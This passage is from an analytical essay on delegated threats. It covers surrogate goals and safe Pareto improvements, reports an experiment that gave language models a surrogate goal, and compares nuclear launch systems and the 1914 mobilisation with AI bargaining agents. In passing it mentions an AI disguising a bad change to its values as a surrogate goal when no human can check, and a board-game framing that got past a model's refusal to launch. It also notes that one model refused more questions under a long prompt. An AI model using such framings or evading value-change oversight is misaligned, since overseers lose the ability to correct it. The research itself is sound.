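The first two columns of payoffs are identical, so the commissions should make the same demands in both games. The only difference is that a clash does no harm under the new instructions. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert one time in six, so war would break out in one case out of 36 by default, and the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.83 to 1. They would also help if the commissions clashed far more often.

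Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, since a country that disarmed alone would invite invasion. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that such instructions can form a program equilibrium, provided the default already gives each country at least what it could secure on its own.

The proof assumes that removing clearly bad options doesn't change what the representatives do, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for a human commission that knows its country is in no danger. A parliament could make it more realistic by tying the commissioners' pay to the artificial payoffs.

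### Accepting the result of a simulated war

Another safe Pareto improvement is simulated conflict. The agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a simple version, a lottery for a disputed territory in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war.

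Suppose the territory is worth 100, side A would win 70% of the time, and each side would lose 30 by fighting. On average, a real war is worth 40 to A and nothing to B, while the lottery is worth 70 to A and 30 to B.

The two sides don't need to agree exactly about who would win. If A puts its own chances at 80% and B puts its own at 40%, both prefer the lottery to war as long as it gives A a 50% to 90% chance. But they may argue about where in that range to set the odds.

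The loser also has to honour the result. If A loses the lottery, it gets nothing, although a real war would still be worth 40 to it. The stronger side therefore has more reason to break the agreement, and B should want proof that A cannot. DiGiovanni mentions the historical precedents of single combat and "counting coup", in which warriors of the North American plains won honour by touching an enemy without killing him.

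### Why demands must not rise

In the 100-unit game, agents lock in a demand for 60 more often when no deal is worth 20 to each than when it is worth nothing, and both end up worse off on average. A reform that raised the value of no deal from 0 to 20 would therefore help only if the agents went on behaving as before:

| | Value of no deal | Each locks in | Both lock in | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
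| Before the reform | 0 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| After it, if the agents adjust | 20 | 33% | 11% | 46.7 |
| After it, if they behave as before | 20 | 20% | 4% | 48.8 |

The result in the last row is hard to sustain. Against an opponent that locks in 20% of the time, an agent that always locks in now has an expected payoff of 52, compared with 48 for one that stays flexible, so each principal would like its own agent to be more aggressive. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take more risks when they are protected from the consequences.

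Making failure even milder can do more harm. When failing to reach a deal is worth 40 to each agent, both always lock in and each gets only 40. If the agents adjust to a reform in this game, it leaves them better off only if it raises the value of failure above 48, almost as much as they originally expected to get.

A surrogate goal is supposed to solve this problem. The agent that sets the demands still values a failed deal at 0, even though its principal would get 20 from one, so the agent has no reason to demand more.

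But the principal may have chosen the agent or its instructions with the surrogate goal in mind. DiGiovanni distinguishes two tests for this. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same as it would if the other side had not joined the arrangement. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands the same as it would if it had known in advance that the other side would not join. Suppose an agent demands 60 from everyone because it expects most opponents to have made conflict harmless. If it had known that this opponent had not done so, it would have demanded 50. The agent passes the first test but fails the second, and an opponent outside the arrangement faces a higher demand while conflict remains fully harmful.

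Demands could also rise without anyone planning it. A company that keeps the agents with the best results will tend to select aggressive ones once failed deals do less damage. Inspecting a single agent would not reveal this, because each one could be following its original instructions.

### Teaching language models to care about burnt money

In April 2026 Oesterheld and colleagues published the first experiments on giving language models a surrogate goal. They wrote their 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In a second version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as to spend the money baking pineapple pizzas.

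The study tested models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were already old when it came out. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times to estimate how often a model gave in. A method succeeded if a model using it gave in to the money-burning threat as often as the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary threat.

The researchers first had to make the models respond sensibly to threats. In early trials, some models never gave in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones.

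The simplest way to add the surrogate goal was a long prompt that explained the idea and gave examples. Another method, which the researchers call scaffolding, used a program to split the task into three separate requests. A model first decided whether the text contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one that would cost the threatener the same, and finally answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. In a variant, a model with extra training did the rewriting. The last method was fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 to answer money-burning threats with the responses it or GPT-4 had given to ordinary ones, and tested it on 32 scenarios it had not seen.

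| Method | Match with the response to ordinary threats | Change in choices when money might burn without a threat | Effect on tests of general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | Much worse than the others | A bit over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without | Large losses for some models |
| Three requests | Close second | 1–5% | None or very small |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% | None or very small |

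The third column comes from 1,216 scenarios in which banknotes might burn for reasons other than a threat, such as an accident or a work of art. A good surrogate goal should not change the agent's behavior in these scenarios, because Bob doesn't want it to waste effort rescuing other people's banknotes. The long prompt also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, while the other two methods hardly did. With the long prompt, Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, did much worse on general tests, apparently because Claude refused more questions.

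Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-request method because it has small side effects. Keeping the requests separate probably matters, since a model that is told the threat is only to burn money may conclude that its user is in no danger and refuse to give in. The ranking of the two best methods is less certain, because there was no clean comparison of them on the same model. Only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, and it refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios were usable for the three-request method. Training GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than training it on GPT-4's.

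The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business could also answer negative ads with positive ones. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The study shows that developers can give an agent a surrogate goal, but it doesn't show that anyone would target that goal, because no threatener in the study chose between the two threats.

### Whether a threatener would switch

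Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes it will work. In the earlier example, suppose she is 95% sure the surrogate goal is genuine, and expects the agent to ignore the new threat if it is not. She then does better by threatening to buy $100 worth of ads than by threatening to burn $100. DiGiovanni suggests compensating threateners for this risk by letting them make a cheaper surrogate threat. With these numbers, a threat to burn about $48 would have to work as well as a threat to buy $100 worth of ads. If she is only 90% sure, the figure falls to about $5, and below 89% no discount is enough. Small doubts can therefore defeat the scheme when a threat usually succeeds.

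Bob could let Alice inspect his agent. The program that makes the three requests is ordinary code and fairly easy to read, but Bob could also easily remove it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that the parties can verify afterwards. This approach may suit a promise to leave an army at home better than a promise about an agent's goals.

Alice may also know her own costs better than Bob does. If she owns a newspaper, negative ads cost her very little, and burning money in public might make her look ridiculous. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this uncertainty. Bob wants all threats to target the surrogate goal, without making threats more attractive than before. But if he makes the surrogate threat cheap enough to attract a newspaper owner, he also makes threats more profitable for everyone else, so he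 probably has to accept that some threateners will still choose the ads.

Alice could also threaten to do both. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* warns that caring more about the surrogate goal does not prevent this, because a threatener may want the threat to be as large as possible. It recommends a surrogate goal unrelated to the original one, so that no single act harms both. For example, preventing murder would be a poor surrogate for someone who wants to stay alive. It also suggests a goal without an upper limit. Burnt money fits this well, because Alice can always threaten to burn more. If her budget is limited, spending on ads also leaves her less to burn.

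### Selling the loss to an outsider

A surrogate goal requires an agent to dislike something that does its principal no harm. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) found a way to make the loss real without wasting anything. Their method would work as follows in the 100-unit game.

The principals agree in advance that if both agents lock in 60, they will still make a deal but give all 100 units to whoever holds a certain security. Each principal gets nothing in that case, as before, so each agent still locks in its demand 20% of the time. The security pays out 100 units in 4% of cases, so an outsider who expects this should pay about 4 for it. The principals sell the security and split the proceeds, so each expects 50 instead of 48, as much as if neither agent could commit.

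This works like insurance in reverse, since the principals receive a fixed sum first and pay out if bargaining fails. But the buyer profits from that failure, and so has a reason to bribe an agent to lock in. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the buyer cannot influence the agents. They also assume that the principals make no other commitments before the sale, and suggest hiding the price until the game is over. The contract must also be enforceable, because once both agents lock in, both principals would rather keep the 100 units.

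They also tested simpler schemes on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements much more common than earlier methods did. It also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt, because they could argue about who should pay whom. Because the payoffs were random, these results are weak evidence of how often real negotiations would allow such a scheme.

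### Whether both sides would sign up

Even if an arrangement makes everyone better off, one side may gain by refusing it or by insisting on another. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied this problem for programs that can read each other's code. They proposed renegotiation programs, each of which contains an ordinary bargaining program. A renegotiation program first works out what would happen if both sides used their ordinary programs. If the result would be wasteful and both renegotiation programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they do what the ordinary programs would have done.

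In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. The first slot gives their principals payoffs of 3 and 1, the second gives them 1 and 3, and the third gives each 1. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Renegotiation programs could then switch to the third slot. The researchers proved that each principal would be willing to use such a program, as long as it is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so, because adding the option to renegotiate leaves a principal no worse off if the other side refuses.

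The principals might still disagree about which improvement to accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that, under similar assumptions, each principal can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1. They also proved that renegotiation cannot guarantee more.

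The value of this guarantee depends on which deals are possible. If the 100-unit game allows only splits between 60–40 and 40–60, each side is guaranteed at least 40. If one side could take everything, the guarantee falls to 0, which is no better than a failed deal. Even a guarantee of 0 would help if failure meant a war in which each side lost 50.

The assumption about punishment is the weakest part of the argument. In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni concedes that an agent might bargain harder against anyone known to use safe Pareto improvements, without looking at the details of their program. Under the published method for securing the guarantee, an agent also offers its fallback unconditionally, which encourages exploitation. DiGiovanni expects making the offer conditional would fix this, but has not confirmed it.

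A safe Pareto improvement is better for Bob than the default, but he might prefer a credible policy of never giving in. If Alice learns of that policy before she commits, she makes no threat, and Bob loses nothing instead of $280. If she has already committed, he loses $1,000. Whether Bob adopts a surrogate goal therefore depends partly on who he thinks will commit first.

Someone other than the principals could introduce the arrangement. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a person who chooses which of two games others will play. A marketplace for AI agents could use this reasoning to choose its rules without predicting how the agents would bargain or waiting for each principal to volunteer.

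Timing may be a bigger obstacle than motive. DiGiovanni argues that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other commitments, and warns that developers could rule them out by accident. For example, an AI forbidden to change its values without human approval couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if it could no longer reach anyone. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case and thinks it would add very little risk. That seems optimistic, because with nobody there to check, an AI with a bad reason for changing its values could describe the change as a surrogate goal.

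## What the cases have in common and where AI agents differ

AI agents that bind themselves still exist mainly in theory and in small experiments, so almost all practical experience of delegated threats comes from governments. How well that experience applies to AI agents depends on which features of the military systems made them safe or dangerous.

| | Who or what carries out the threat | Did the adversary know? | How reliable was the trigger? | Was there an override? | What happened in a crisis |
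|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire force | The government at home, after its soldiers die | Yes | Deaths are hard to miss, but their cause may be unclear | Yes, until the government orders a response | Berlin: no attack, but pressure that killed no soldiers. Korea, 1950: an attack, then American intervention |
| Pre-delegation | Military commanders | Air defence only; at most suspected otherwise | Poor, since a broken radio link or a small clash could look like a major attack | The commander could hold back, and superiors could withdraw permission if they could reach him | Cuba, 1962: Moscow withdrew any permission it had given, and nobody fired a nuclear weapon |
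| Launch on warning | The president, within minutes, then launch crews | The United States kept this uncertain on purpose | Poor for a single display, much better when officers compared sensors | Yes, until launch | 1979 and 1980: officers caught every false alarm before a president had to decide |
| Perimeter | Duty officers in most accounts, then machines | Not until after the Soviet Union had collapsed | Probably good, because several conditions had to hold together, but no war ever tested it | The leaders at first, then the duty officers | No known activation |

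Governments seem to have avoided making a threat both public and automatic. Adversaries could count the soldiers in a tripwire force, but the government that sent them could still decide not to avenge them. Perimeter left less for leaders to decide than the other arrangements did, but the Soviet Union never announced it. Reiter's view that governments avoid commitments they cannot get out of would explain this.

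The comparison with AI agents has limits. An AI agent could be bound by a deposit in a smart contract, which is public and which the program takes without anyone's approval. Such an agent would be closer to Schelling's black box with a roulette wheel than to anything a nuclear power is known to have used.

### Deterrence, haste and mistakes

A delegated threat can deter an attack, change the time pressure on leaders, and be carried out by mistake. Arguments about these systems often fail to separate these effects, although a system can do well on one and badly on another.

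Launch on warning makes an attack on missile silos less attractive, and a government that trusts this option has less reason to strike first in a crisis. But the option puts the president under extreme time pressure once an alarm sounds.

Perimeter was supposed to give Soviet leaders a reason to wait during an alarm, though it could deter very little while it was secret. Pre-delegation similarly reduced the need for a president to act before he was killed, but it gave several commanders the chance to make a mistake. A tripwire force adds few false triggers, but it can make the attacker hurry, as Stalin did in 1950.

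A secret system can therefore be worth having even if it deters nobody. Suppose that leaders without a backup system have a 0.3% chance per year of launching on a false alarm, and that a backup they trust lowers this to 0.1%. If the backup has a 0.05% chance per year of firing by mistake, the total risk falls from 0.3% to 0.15%. But if the leaders would never have launched on a warning, which is roughly what Podvig believes about the Soviet Union, the backup cannot make them less likely to do so. It then adds 0.05% to a risk that was close to zero, and only its deterrent effect could justify it.

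### What the absence of a nuclear war can prove

None of these nuclear systems ever fired in a conflict. Their defenders can say that they deterred attacks and did not malfunction, but an attack that never happens leaves no record of why it didn't. The Berlin papers offer a rare hint that the attack was never planned.

In *How Dangerous?*, the historian of nuclear strategy Francis Gavin (2020) argues against alarm, noting that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since August 1945, despite many crises and some wars that involved nuclear powers. He suggests that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was in Cuba. D'Ambruoso (2021) offers an explanation in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, arguing that nuclear crises stayed under control because almost everyone feared losing control of them.

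That is plausible, and it fits Khrushchev's behaviour in October 1962. But if fear of losing control made leaders careful, a system they consider perfectly safe could make them less careful. Harold Brown's assurance that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable response to a computer error would then have been slightly dangerous even if true.

Near misses contain more information than quiet years, but people interpret them in opposite ways. Suppose one analyst thinks a serious false alarm has a 0.01% chance of causing a launch, and another thinks the chance is 2%. The first estimate implies a 99.9% chance of getting through ten serious alarms without a launch, and the second implies an 82% chance. If ten such alarms pass without a launch, someone who began by giving the two estimates equal weight should now give the first 55%, so the ten alarms barely help to distinguish between estimates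 that differ by a factor of 200.

The details of a near miss can be more useful than its outcome. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina with two hydrogen bombs on board. Five of the six safety devices on one of them failed, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019), a blog about nuclear weapons. Even if one working device was enough, the break-up of the aircraft probably triggered or damaged several at once, which means the bomb had fewer independent safeguards than its designers had counted. If each device had failed independently with a probability of 10%, the chance of losing at least five would have been about one in 18,000.

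The same blog describes a more encouraging accident in Arkansas in 1980. A worker dropped a heavy socket down a missile silo, and it punctured a fuel tank. The resulting explosion threw the 740-ton silo cover 600 feet. The nine-megaton warhead landed near the entry gate, but its safety features worked.

### Sagan's argument and the reply

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tried to get beyond this stalemate by comparing two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. High reliability theorists had studied places such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, where the work is dangerous but there are few accidents. In Sagan's description, quoted in the blog article *High reliability organizations* (2019), they believe that "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". They recommend putting safety first,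 installing backups, training people thoroughly and learning from mistakes.

The rival theory comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called some disasters normal accidents. He argued that if a system's parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in, the system will eventually have a serious accident, however hard people try to prevent it. Sagan added that people in organisations have their own interests. Officers want readiness for war as well as safety, and people who expect blame for an error have a reason to hide it, which stops others learning from the error.

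Sagan tested the theories on the Cuban missile crisis. If the optimists were right, American forces should have been at their most careful then, since everyone knew how serious a mistake could be. He found a series of dangerous errors. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at other bases. At one in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it rang the bell for war. Pilots in nuclear-armed fighters were already heading for take-off when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

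Three days later, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. The Air Force had hurriedly turned this radar to face Cuba as an extra safeguard. Operators had loaded a test tape simulating a launch from Cuba just as a real satellite came over the horizon. The mistake became clear when no explosion followed.

In other cases, nobody made an obvious error. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells Sagan's story of an Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California that was ready for a test launch when the crisis began. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base but still carried out the test on schedule on 26 October. A Soviet observer who knew about the warheads could have taken the launch for an attack. Each group at the base was doing its job, but apparently no one was responsible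 for noticing how the two activities would look together.

The alarms of 1980 fit Sagan's theory too. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, the test message that carried the false numbers was meant to make the system more efficient, but it added a new way for the system to fail. NORAD also told the Senate investigators that its computers or communication equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had recorded these events before June 1980, which would have made it hard to learn from them.

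The reply to Sagan is that none of these errors led to a nuclear explosion. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concludes that the people in charge were nearly always prudent, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports him. No officer recommended a launch in 1979 or 1980, and several steps remained before anyone could have used a weapon from the fighters in Wisconsin.

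Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* draws the opposite conclusion from many of the same incidents. It attributes several escapes to individuals who made good decisions, often by disobeying instructions, and says the world has been lucky.

One way to decide between these readings is to ask whether the people who prevented the harm were following procedure. In November 1979, officers compared the display with data straight from the sensors, as they were supposed to, so the safeguard deserves the credit. The Soviet officers who ignored a mistaken alert order in the 1970s departed from their procedure. A government can't rely on such good sense unless it selects and trains officers to question orders, and most armies do the opposite. The outcome on the submarine B-59 seems better described as luck, because the rules left a good deal to a captain who was close to collapse.

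Sagan has the stronger case about whether errors will keep occurring. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), engineers who study accidents, argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the optimists' evidence from high reliability organisations is of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. But neither Sagan's cases nor Perrow's theory shows how often errors would cause an accidental war. It might be once in fifty years or once in fifty thousand, and whether to keep or scrap a system depends on which.

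### The mobilisation plans of 1914

No nuclear launch plan has ever been used in war, so it helps to look at military plans that have. By 1914 the great powers of Europe had spent years preparing to call up millions of reservists and move them to the frontiers by train. After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June, Austria-Hungary decided to crush Serbia, and Germany promised its support. Russia supported Serbia, and France was Russia's ally.

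| Date in 1914 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24–25 July | Russia decides on secret preparations for mobilisation |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Russia orders partial mobilisation, against Austria-Hungary only |
| 30 July | Germany's chancellor urges Austria-Hungary to negotiate; later that day, Russia orders general mobilisation |
| 1 August | Germany mobilises and declares war on Russia |
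| 3–4 August | Germany declares war on France and invades Belgium |

The historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed the First World War on mobilisation plans, claiming it was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables" (quoted in Derrick, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for the British National Archives). Germany planned to beat France before Russia was ready, so each day of Russian preparation left it less time. The German plan also required an attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège almost at once, so for Germany mobilising meant going to war. Taylor wrote in *War by Time-Table* (1969) that "the deterrent failed to deter", and added that readers could find a contemporary moral there if they liked, presumably about nuclear deterrence.

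The political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1984) argues that Europe's leaders hurried because they greatly overestimated the advantage of attacking, not because of the railways. If attackers win easily, a small head start can decide a war. In his view, moving first helps a country only if it can do so in secret, if this changes the balance of forces, and if the change lets it take or hold valuable territory. Leaders in 1914 thought all three conditions held, but they were wrong about the third, as trench warfare soon showed.

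In the debate *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg rejects the idea that military schedules dragged leaders into a war they did not understand. He points out that Russia's leaders kept their early preparations secret, which they would hardly have done if they had thought them harmless. He argues that they knew Germany would have to react and wanted to get as far as possible before it did. On 30 July, the French advised them to claim that they were slowing down but to carry on. Trachtenberg compares this to a poker player raising the stakes.

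The Germans were gambling too. They encouraged Austria-Hungary for weeks because they thought Russia was bluffing. When the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, he changed course and told Vienna that Germany would not be dragged into a world war. By then the British foreign secretary was also offering to help find a settlement. Russia's general mobilisation ended these efforts within a day. In *The Illusion of Limited War*, Jarausch (1969) calls Bethmann's policy a calculated risk and lists Russia's decision among the causes of its failure.

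Trachtenberg accepts that mobilisation cut the diplomacy short, but there had been hardly any diplomacy until mobilisation frightened people into it. "Credibility and risk are two sides to a coin," he writes. Russian preparations gave Bethmann a reason to compromise by convincing him that Russia was serious. But they also showed the German generals how hostile Russia was, so the generals had a reason to fight before it grew stronger. Trachtenberg thinks nobody could have known in advance which effect would be stronger.

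Trachtenberg's critics think he is too kind to Germany. Dale Copeland argues in the same debate that German leaders preferred a major war to any settlement on offer, so the order of the mobilisations hardly matters. Stephen Schuker largely agrees with Copeland. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes a century of debate in which no consensus has lasted. Yet all three historians reject the idea that mobilisation timetables forced leaders into war.

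Hamilton agrees in *War Planning* that a small group of leaders chose war in each country. Five of the six major powers then entered the war more or less according to plan. The exception was Italy, which had promised to send an army to the Rhine to help Germany but declared itself neutral. A government could evidently refuse to carry out its plan, at least if nobody was about to invade it.

The German emperor came close to using an override as well. On the evening of 1 August, a telegram from London seemed to promise that France would stay neutral if Germany did not attack it. Wilhelm II told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The year before, the General Staff had stopped updating its separate plan for an eastern war. Wilhelm halted the troops about to enter Luxembourg, though a small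 party had already crossed the border. The telegram turned out to rest on a misunderstanding, and a few hours later Wilhelm let Moltke go ahead. After the war, the general who had run the military railways published a book arguing that he could have moved four of the seven armies east by the middle of August.

Taylor was therefore wrong that the timetables forced the war, but the plans did remove options. Germany had only one plan, which began with invading neutral countries, and the people who might have stopped it had only hours to think of an alternative. Leaders could have stopped until the end but mostly chose not to, and an override is of little use when the person who holds it has already decided to take the risk.

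### Where AI agents should be safer

Nobody could test a nuclear launch system under real conditions, but a developer can put an AI agent through as many practice negotiations as it can pay for. If about 3,000 runs produce no false trigger, the developer can be 95% confident that the false-trigger rate is below 0.1%. Collecting the same evidence about a nuclear system would take about 3,000 years at one trial a year. The developer can also test a separate copy of the agent that has no access to real money, whereas NORAD had to test on its live computers.

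This advantage holds only for the kinds of situation that the tests include. GPT-5.2 would have passed a test that used only Payne's games without a deadline. An opponent who wants to make an agent misfire, or to stop it from carrying out a justified threat, will also look for situations that the developer missed. The false-trigger rate may therefore be far higher in use than in random tests. Sagan's cases also include a situation that no exercise had covered, the combination of a bear and a wrongly wired bell.

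The Soviet Union couldn't prove that Perimeter worked without showing an enemy how to attack it. Inspection could help two companies avoid this problem if they let a neutral third party examine their AI agents and report only what each agent is committed to and who can stop it. The target of a threat would then know that giving in would end the matter. Doubt about this was the weak point of the automated threat in the Estonian surveys.

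But openness does not always calm people down. In 1914, the German generals had a broadly correct picture of Russian preparations, and it made them more eager to act. An agent that inspects its opponent and finds the opponent about to lock in a high demand has the same reason to lock in first. Inspection is most useful before either side has started committing itself or after both have finished.

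The most obvious difference is the size of the stakes, but a small threat can be as bad a choice as a huge one if the loss from carrying it out is as large relative to what is in dispute. Suppose a buyer's agent threatens to cancel a contract worth $1 million to the buyer unless the supplier cuts the price by $10,000. Carrying out the threat would cost the buyer 100 times the amount in dispute. That is the same ratio as in the earlier nuclear example, so with the other numbers unchanged, the commitment stops being worthwhile at the same false-trigger rate of about 0.4%.

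People survive the mistakes that AI bargaining agents make. At that rate, a company whose agent conducts 1,000 such negotiations a year would wrongly cancel about four contracts, and it would know within months that something was wrong if it kept count of errors, which NORAD was not doing before June 1980. For a nuclear system, the same rate per year means one mistake in 250 years, but the first could start a nuclear war. A court can also order a company to pay compensation, while nobody can recall a missile. The stakes stay small only as long as companies and governments limit agents to minor negotiations.

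### Where AI agents could be more dangerous

Speed is the clearest danger with AI agents. Officers needed about half an hour to end the alarm of 3 June 1980, and even the supposedly unstoppable plans of 1914 took days to unfold. Two AI agents could exchange threats, misunderstand each other and carry out the threats in less time than a person needs to open a message.

AI agents will not always have to act instantly, however. Presidents had only minutes to use the missiles in silos, but they could wait to use those on submarines. A company that has been cheated can usually cancel a contract just as well the next day, so a threat with a day's delay may deter almost as well as an instant one. Speed helps mainly when agents are racing to commit first. Van Evera's conditions apply there too, since an agent gains from committing first when the other side can't see it coming and will have to accept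 the result. The closest historical parallel is therefore Russia's secret preparations in 1914 rather than launch on warning.

Copies of an AI agent share its faults. Only one of about thirty Soviet command posts obeyed the mistaken alert order of the 1970s, because each set of officers judged the order separately. Thirty copies of one program with the same instructions would probably all have obeyed or all have refused.

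Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance per day of wrongly carrying out a threat. If their errors are independent, about one agent misfires each day, which the company can handle. If they all share the same fault, they all misfire together on about one day in 1,000. The average number of errors is the same, but the shared fault may bankrupt the company. Before that day, the company would usually have a clean record and little reason to suspect a fault. Checking an agent with another copy of itself adds little protection, as with the bomb whose safety devices mostly failed together. After the alarm of 6 June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, according to a Pentagon account that Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces cites. Companies that all buy their agents from the same few developers may find it hard to get a backup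 that different.

Sharing also has a benefit, because a developer that finds a fault can correct every copy in a day. The officers Sagan describes had to admit a mistake, report it and persuade other units to change, and they often had reasons not to.

A trigger expressed in words can be misread, a problem people had long before machines did. Eisenhower's officials worried about what commanders would count as a major assault, and Savitsky had to judge whether he was under attack at all. An AI agent with orders to cancel a contract if the supplier negotiates in bad faith has to make a similar judgement. Wording that should not matter can affect that judgement, as it did in Touchent's experiment, and the supplier writes much of what the agent reads.

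The obvious remedy is an exact condition, such as a payment not arriving by noon on a certain date, but this creates other problems. The payment may be late because of a bank holiday, and an opponent who knows the exact condition can do a lot of harm without meeting it, as East Germany did by building the Berlin Wall. Unlike Savitsky, agents can usually ask the other side what it meant.

The last difference is that with an AI agent there may be no person who can refuse to carry out the threat. The strongest historical argument against leaving a threat entirely to an agent is that several of the military cases ended well because a person hesitated. That argument is weakened by the fact that human delegates also shot down the U-2 over Cuba without permission, and in 1914 the people with the power to refuse mostly went along. Language models can refuse too, although in Touchent's tests presenting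 the launch as a move in a board game was enough to get past the refusal. An opponent or a careless principal could get past such a refusal unintentionally.

A person who approves an agent's threats is a safeguard only if that person can check the facts without relying on the agent. In 1980 officers had data straight from the sensors and still gave too much weight to the screen. Podvig asks in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces what they would have done if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. Calling a higher command centre might not have helped, since the officers there might not have known how the system had reached its conclusion. A manager who sees only a bargaining agent's summary, and not the original messages and bank records, is like an officer who has the screen but no sensor data.
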